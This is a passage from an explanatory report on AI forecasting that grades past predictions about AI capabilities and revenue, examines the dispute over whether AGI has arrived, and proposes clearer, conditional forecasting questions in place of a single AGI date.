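| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
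| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

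Cotra's score on the journal paper depends heavily on whether one part of the task is graded. AI had clearly produced new mathematics, and she felt that it had met her forecast "in spirit". Other people replied that AI agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. Her 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the mathematics is enough, but 0.04 if the paper also has to be readable and AI doesn't manage that by the end of the year.

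For the birthday party, AI seemed able to do each step, such as choosing a date, sending invitations and ordering a cake, but Cotra found no documented case of it doing them all. It may not have been reliable enough, or people may not have thought a party worth the effort and expense of setting up an AI agent. The lack of automated wedding planning is better evidence of a real limit, because a company that could offer it would have a strong reason to do so.

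Planned Obsolescence also warns that Cotra chose these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Partly for this reason, she didn't think AI's early success on them should automatically raise her probabilities for milestones such as full automation of AI research.

### Todd's review found that most forecasts were too slow

Todd's October review covered superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought people would have done quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

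His own formal forecasts, made for LEAP, were more optimistic than most but still too low on two benchmarks. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the same date, and he reports that AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the test's hard problems around the same time, so the two scores may be for different sets of problems, but both are above his forecast.

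Todd blames two mistakes. He placed his forecasts between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives a forecast of 8% after two more periods, while continued doubling would bring it to 16%.

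Revenue again grew faster than most people expected. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning $90 billion a year at the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, part by part in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Revenue is slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI's valuation is behind. The grade for coding ability depends on which version of the forecast the project uses. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

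Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and he thinks they were right. The claim in his title, that almost everyone underestimated AI, fits the forecasts about benchmarks and revenue better than those about the wider economy.

### Ordinary work is behind mathematics

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%. An AI system could therefore answer 94% of FrontierMath's questions but fail most of these projects.

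When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, so progress on such work has not been slow. Freelance work started from a much lower level than mathematics, and a single date for "human-level AI" can't describe both.

Shopping by AI agents has grown more slowly than some forecasters expected. In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would report that more than 5% of its online sales came from AI agents, and that agent-related advertising spending would reach $5 billion. As far as the report could establish, neither happened within the year. The founder of the company Instinct reported about $1 billion in annual transactions, so people were using agents to buy things, but far less than the prediction required.

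Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines expect. The freelance and shopping results fit this view quite well, but the revenue figures don't, because customers spent money on AI faster than either group predicted.

### Early arrivals are the first to be graded

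Grading long-range forecasts before their dates can make correct forecasts look too late. Suppose researchers forecast when AI will be able to do each of 100 independent tasks, with a median of 20 years for each, and all their probabilities are right. After three years, AI will be able to do about ten of the tasks. A reviewer who graded only those ten would find every forecast at least 17 years too late.

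The same distortion can affect the AI Impacts tasks. The two mathematical forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.83. Adding house wiring and the machine-learning paper, and counting neither as done, lowers the average to 0.42. If the researchers' probabilities were right, their expected score would be about 0.09, so their forecasts still look poor, but less so than when only the mathematical ones are scored.

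The two mathematical surprises also came from the same advances, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. An event with a 10% chance is not extraordinary by itself. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and several benchmarks, where the deadlines were only a year or two away, which strengthens the case that they were too cautious.

Some capabilities are easier to check than others, which also distorts the scores. Anyone with a proof checker can confirm a theorem, and a company can report a benchmark score on the day it releases a model. It takes much longer to find out whether AI can manage a wedding, wire houses safely or give good legal advice for years. If reviewers grade only what is easy to check, they will mostly grade the work that is easiest to train AI to do, because developers can use the same checks in training.

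### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

On September 6, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips by writing on X that "AGI has arrived" (Duprey, *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, 2026). It was his second such announcement that year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If the first announcement was correct, GPT-6 Astra did not bring about AGI. Huang didn't define AGI, so his claim can't be graded.

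The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the market research company Forrester agrees with this criticism but argues that Marcus has raised his own standard for AGI. He helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but during the dispute he cited ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

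In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. His list of tasks makes such a forecast easier to check than Huang's statement, but some doubt remains. In his review of 2025, he said that no system had solved more than four of the tasks he had set with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, "or maybe any". He was clearly wrong on a narrower question. According to Todd, when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make breakthroughs in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

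Forrester defined AGI in advance, describing it in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected the first stage, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. A year later it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached that stage, based partly on its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people find easy. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. Astra also wrote its own tools while playing.

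Forrester's verdict is more lenient than its definition of AGI, which requires a system to act across domains, because the first stage only requires a system to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester also says that Astra only just meets two of the three criteria and that current models collaborate unreliably. Someone who required a system to meet all three reliably in many domains could conclude from the same evidence that AGI has not arrived. According to the article, stage one came a year earlier than anyone had thought possible, although 2026 is within Forrester's own range.

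Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that real interest rates should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Markets did not seem to react to Huang's announcement. This is some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but under many definitions AGI could exist without causing it.

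### A forecast with no conditions

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. According to State of AI Report (2026), each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses.

In its latest grades, the State of AI Report sensibly judges predictions with several conditions on every condition instead of only the easiest. For example, it had predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and influence the 2026 elections. The opposition spread, but the elections had not taken place when the report published its grades in October, so it counted the prediction as only partly right.

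The success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses. The success rate was 20% if every condition had to hold, or 45% with half credit for the partly right ones. It could have been as high as 70% if meeting the easiest condition were enough.

The forecasters haven't always graded their own predictions so strictly. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cited reached 89.53% with about a fifth, so it missed both conditions, yet they called the prediction a hit. Readers can spot this only because the prediction included numbers and the forecasters published their reasons.

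One of their nine predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", with no event or threshold. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), calls it the only one of the nine that is impossible to grade. The rule about grading every condition doesn't help, because the prediction has no conditions.

Lee also gives reasons for leaving AGI undefined. The line may be more a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. And since no definition of AGI has general support, choosing one would largely decide the answer, so leaving it out could be more honest. But someone will still have to choose a definition in 2027, after seeing what AI can do. That grader could call the prediction correct by looking at mathematics or wrong by looking at house wiring.

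## When is a single threshold reasonable, and how can questions be written better?

Forecasting a single date for advanced AI can be reasonable, even though nobody can grade the prediction "AGI 2027". Hard tasks may share a common core, so that a machine that masters some of them soon masters the rest. If gaps remain, AI that does AI research could close them quickly. Governments and companies can also plan around one date more easily than around ten. And developers will find it harder to train a system to pass a battery of tests than to pass one.

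### Do hard tasks share a common core?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this by finding the single factor, a kind of overall ability score, that accounts for the most variation in results. This factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), 75% across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In people, it usually accounts for 40–60%.

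This shows that some models are better than others at nearly everything, but not that one ability produces another. Newer and larger models tend to improve in all areas. Children's vocabulary and running speed also rise together between ages five and twelve, though learning new words doesn't make a child run faster. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on which models are in the sample, because ability rises with release date and computing power. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

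Abilities that improve at the same rate can also reach human level years apart. If scores on two tests both rise by ten points a year, but one starts at 50 and the other at 10, the first reaches 90 four years before the second.

A large gap in AI ability can close quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. But some simple weaknesses have lasted. In November 2026, when AI had already solved a Millennium Prize problem, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be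 right consistently across repeated tries and slight variations of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved vision.

Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question whether this unevenness is a basic property of AI or appears only because we compare machines with people. The common-core premise would be much stronger if, among models of similar size and age, progress in one field predicted later progress in fields that developers hadn't trained for.

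### Would automated research close the gaps?

This premise doesn't depend on a common core. If every remaining weakness is a research problem, AI that does research well could fix them one after another. The time between milestones then depends on how much research speeds up. A gap that would take ten years to close at the old pace would take just over five at 1.9 times that pace, METR's main estimate for Anthropic. Closing it within a year would require ten times the old pace.

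Automation might not speed up progress much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that if progress is getting harder, labs may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and people checked and revised it.) The premise would be better supported if weaknesses unrelated to AI research, such as poor vision or unreliable legal advice, disappeared faster as AI did more of the research.

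If automated research would come first and the other milestones would soon follow, a forecast of automated research would be more useful than a forecast of "AGI". But that premise doesn't apply equally to everything people bundle with AGI. Robots still need factories, and no research lab can tell whether it has made a machine sentient.

### Who needs one date?

Some people do need a forecast for a single threshold. Someone planning a pension system for a world without paid human work needs to know when machines could do the last kind of job, which is roughly what high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) measures. A shared forecast can also help people coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around.

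Other decisions depend on events that might come earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI that can engineer a pandemic, or one that can attack power grids, could arrive before or after AGI. A government preparing for either would learn little from the date of HLMI, which might come after the threat.

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each decision on the evidence relevant to it. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to changes in the job market. They also suggest specific events that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or doing more than half of AI research. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters need conditional questions for that, meaning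 questions about what will happen if something else happens first.

### Is a joint test harder to pass by narrow tuning?

Developers sometimes tune models for particular tests. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking. They also report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. This suggests that the model may have seen the questions in training.

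Requiring a system to pass many tests makes it harder to succeed through narrow tuning. If tuning gives a system a 50% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a one in a million chance of passing them all. But a system with general ability and a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 18 out of 20 raises that system's chance to 92%, while the tuned system's chance is about 1 in 5,000.

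Real tests are not independent, since a developer who tunes for one will probably tune for others, so these figures overstate the protection. Still, this is the most convincing of the four premises. It doesn't require the abilities to arrive together, and it supports a broad test that allows some failures, unlike the Metaculus questions, where one video game or model car can delay the result.

### Levels of AGI

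In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing a single threshold with "Levels of AGI". They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, meaning whether it does one kind of task or a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Above the first level, they compare its performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
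|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go program | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

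A separate scale describes autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Autonomy is partly a choice, because a company can use a very capable system only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues leave out sentience because they define AGI by what a system can do.

The levels make some disagreements easier to see. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition of AGI to the virtuoso level, but think many other definitions fit the competent level. Two people with different dates for "AGI" might therefore agree about when each level will be reached.

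The scheme doesn't yet define exactly when a system reaches a level. A competent general system must perform well on "most" mental tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set a pass mark, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to classifying systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the levels rated AI as "emerging" but not "competent".

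A later proposal from the same company, Google DeepMind, is easier to turn into a forecasting question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides mental ability into ten faculties, such as learning, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of those adults each system beats in each faculty. Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

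### Ten scores and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues have already scored two systems on their own ten abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
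| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but three of the ten scores did not change. Extrapolating the total gives 100% before 2028, which would require memory storage, still at zero, to improve very quickly. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores on their website only for these two models, so newer models had no official score.

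Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to 51%. Leaving memory storage out would raise the total to 63%. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

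Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati recalculates the total with a range of averages that punish weaknesses more and more heavily. Averaged over that range, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (The starting total for GPT-5 was 58%, from an earlier version of the scores.)

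This fixes one problem but adds another arbitrary choice, the number used to replace scores of zero. The geometric mean, one of the averages in the range, is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would raise it to about 39%. For forecasting, asking about each ability separately is simpler and leaves the weighting to whoever uses the answers.

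### Letting a panel decide

Some questions leave the result to a later panel vote, as LEAP does for AGI. The panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question, and it can refuse to count a system that met the criteria through a loophole. Combining several judgments also reduces random error. If each of nine panelists independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly, the majority is right 90% of the time.

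That advantage shrinks if the panelists all make the same mistake, for example because they have seen the same impressive demonstration. Forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology, and the panel's idea of AGI may change over the years. Aguilera Briones adds that definitions of AGI can affect company valuations, contracts and regulation, so it matters who writes the definition, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. An AI company that profits from one answer shouldn't fill all three roles.

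Organisers can reduce these problems by choosing panelists without a financial interest and giving them a written definition. They could also have the panel judge a few existing systems when the question opens, so that forecasters can see how strictly it applies the definition. A panel is most useful for the parts of a question that no test can settle.

### What makes a good forecasting target?

A forecasting question should target a milestone that matters to a decision. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a useful target for a pension planner, but it comes too late for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. A vague label such as "transformative AI" may sound relevant to everyone but not help anyone decide what to do.

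The target should also be as easy to forecast as possible, so simple events that depend only on what AI can do are better. Forecasting when AI will replace most lawyers also requires forecasting regulation and clients' habits. That extra work is worthwhile for a law school, but not for someone who only wants to know how capable AI will be.

Finally, forecasters can interpret a question differently even when the event is well defined. Question writers should specify whether the event occurs when AI becomes able to do something or when it actually does it, and whether forecasts should account for possible wars, bans and deliberate slowdowns. They should also specify whether forecasters are to give their own impression or take other experts' views into account.

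### Rewriting "When will AGI arrive?"

The vague question can become a set like this one. The exact numbers are open to debate, but forecasters and readers can see them.

| Subject | Question | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | When will AI first pass as human in a long conversation with experts? | An independent organiser holds a two-hour test every year. At least half of the expert judges must pick the AI over a real person. |
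| General ability | When will one AI system match a typical adult across all main mental abilities? | It beats the median adult in each of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, on unpublished tests. |
| AI research | When will AI first develop a better successor without human researchers? | An outside evaluator confirms that AI made every technical decision. |
| Sentience | When will specialists think an AI system is probably sentient? | Most members of an independent panel give it at least a 50% chance. |
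| Gap | If the research milestone happens by the end of 2035, what is the chance that general ability will also have arrived by then? What if it doesn't happen? | Only the version whose condition comes true receives a score. |
| Joint | When will AI have met the first three conditions? | The date is that of the last one. |

Organisers could add similar questions for the other gaps. The sentience question is explicitly about opinion because there is no agreed test for sentience, and the joint question leaves sentience out for the same reason.

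The general ability question requires one system, while the joint question allows several. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came from an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra only helped to check the proof. Someone assessing Astra's general ability therefore shouldn't credit it with finding the proof.

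The answers can then be checked against each other. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the end of 2035:

- 80% for conversation
- 50% for AI research
- 60% for general ability
- 90% for general ability if the research milestone has happened, and 30% if it hasn't

The last two answers imply a 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% chance of general ability, which matches the direct answer. They also imply a 0.5 × 90% = 45% chance that both general ability and automated research have arrived. The joint probability of all three milestones can't be higher than 45%, and it can't be lower than 45% − 20% = 25%, because there is only a 20% chance that the conversation milestone is missing. If the forecaster answers 55% to the joint question, at least one answer is wrong, and the forecaster can go back and find it.

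Organisers should check each person's answers before combining them, since group medians can clash or match by accident.

The difference between 90% and 30% shows that this forecaster thinks the two milestones are closely linked, but not that automated research would *cause* general ability, since a sudden increase in computing power could cause both. Alexander makes the same point about elections. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that its policies were the cause.

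### What the better questions cost

The number of questions grows quickly as milestones are added. Four milestones make six pairs, but the ten faculties would make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. Each question is also likely to attract fewer people, as Metaculus' question about the wait for superintelligence did. Organisers can limit the work by giving most people a random selection of questions and asking a smaller group to answer the whole set, which is enough for consistency checks.

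Conditional questions are particularly unpopular with prediction markets. Alexander explains that a market must refund everyone if the condition is never met, and that such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. AI forecasters could answer thousands of them cheaply, and they now match the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions around late 2025, they did significantly worse. The best forecasters, human or machine, are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

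Another drawback of precise questions is that a benchmark becomes less informative once developers aim for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI progress was outpacing the tests meant to measure it.

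Tests stay useful for longer if they are kept secret, and Morris and colleagues recommend adding new tasks over time. But if the organisers make the tasks harder after people have made their forecasts, those forecasts are no longer about the same event. A question with a deadline in 2035 therefore needs a rule for replacing its tests. The rule could fix the comparison group and the score a system has to beat, and let an independent organiser choose new tasks each year within those limits.
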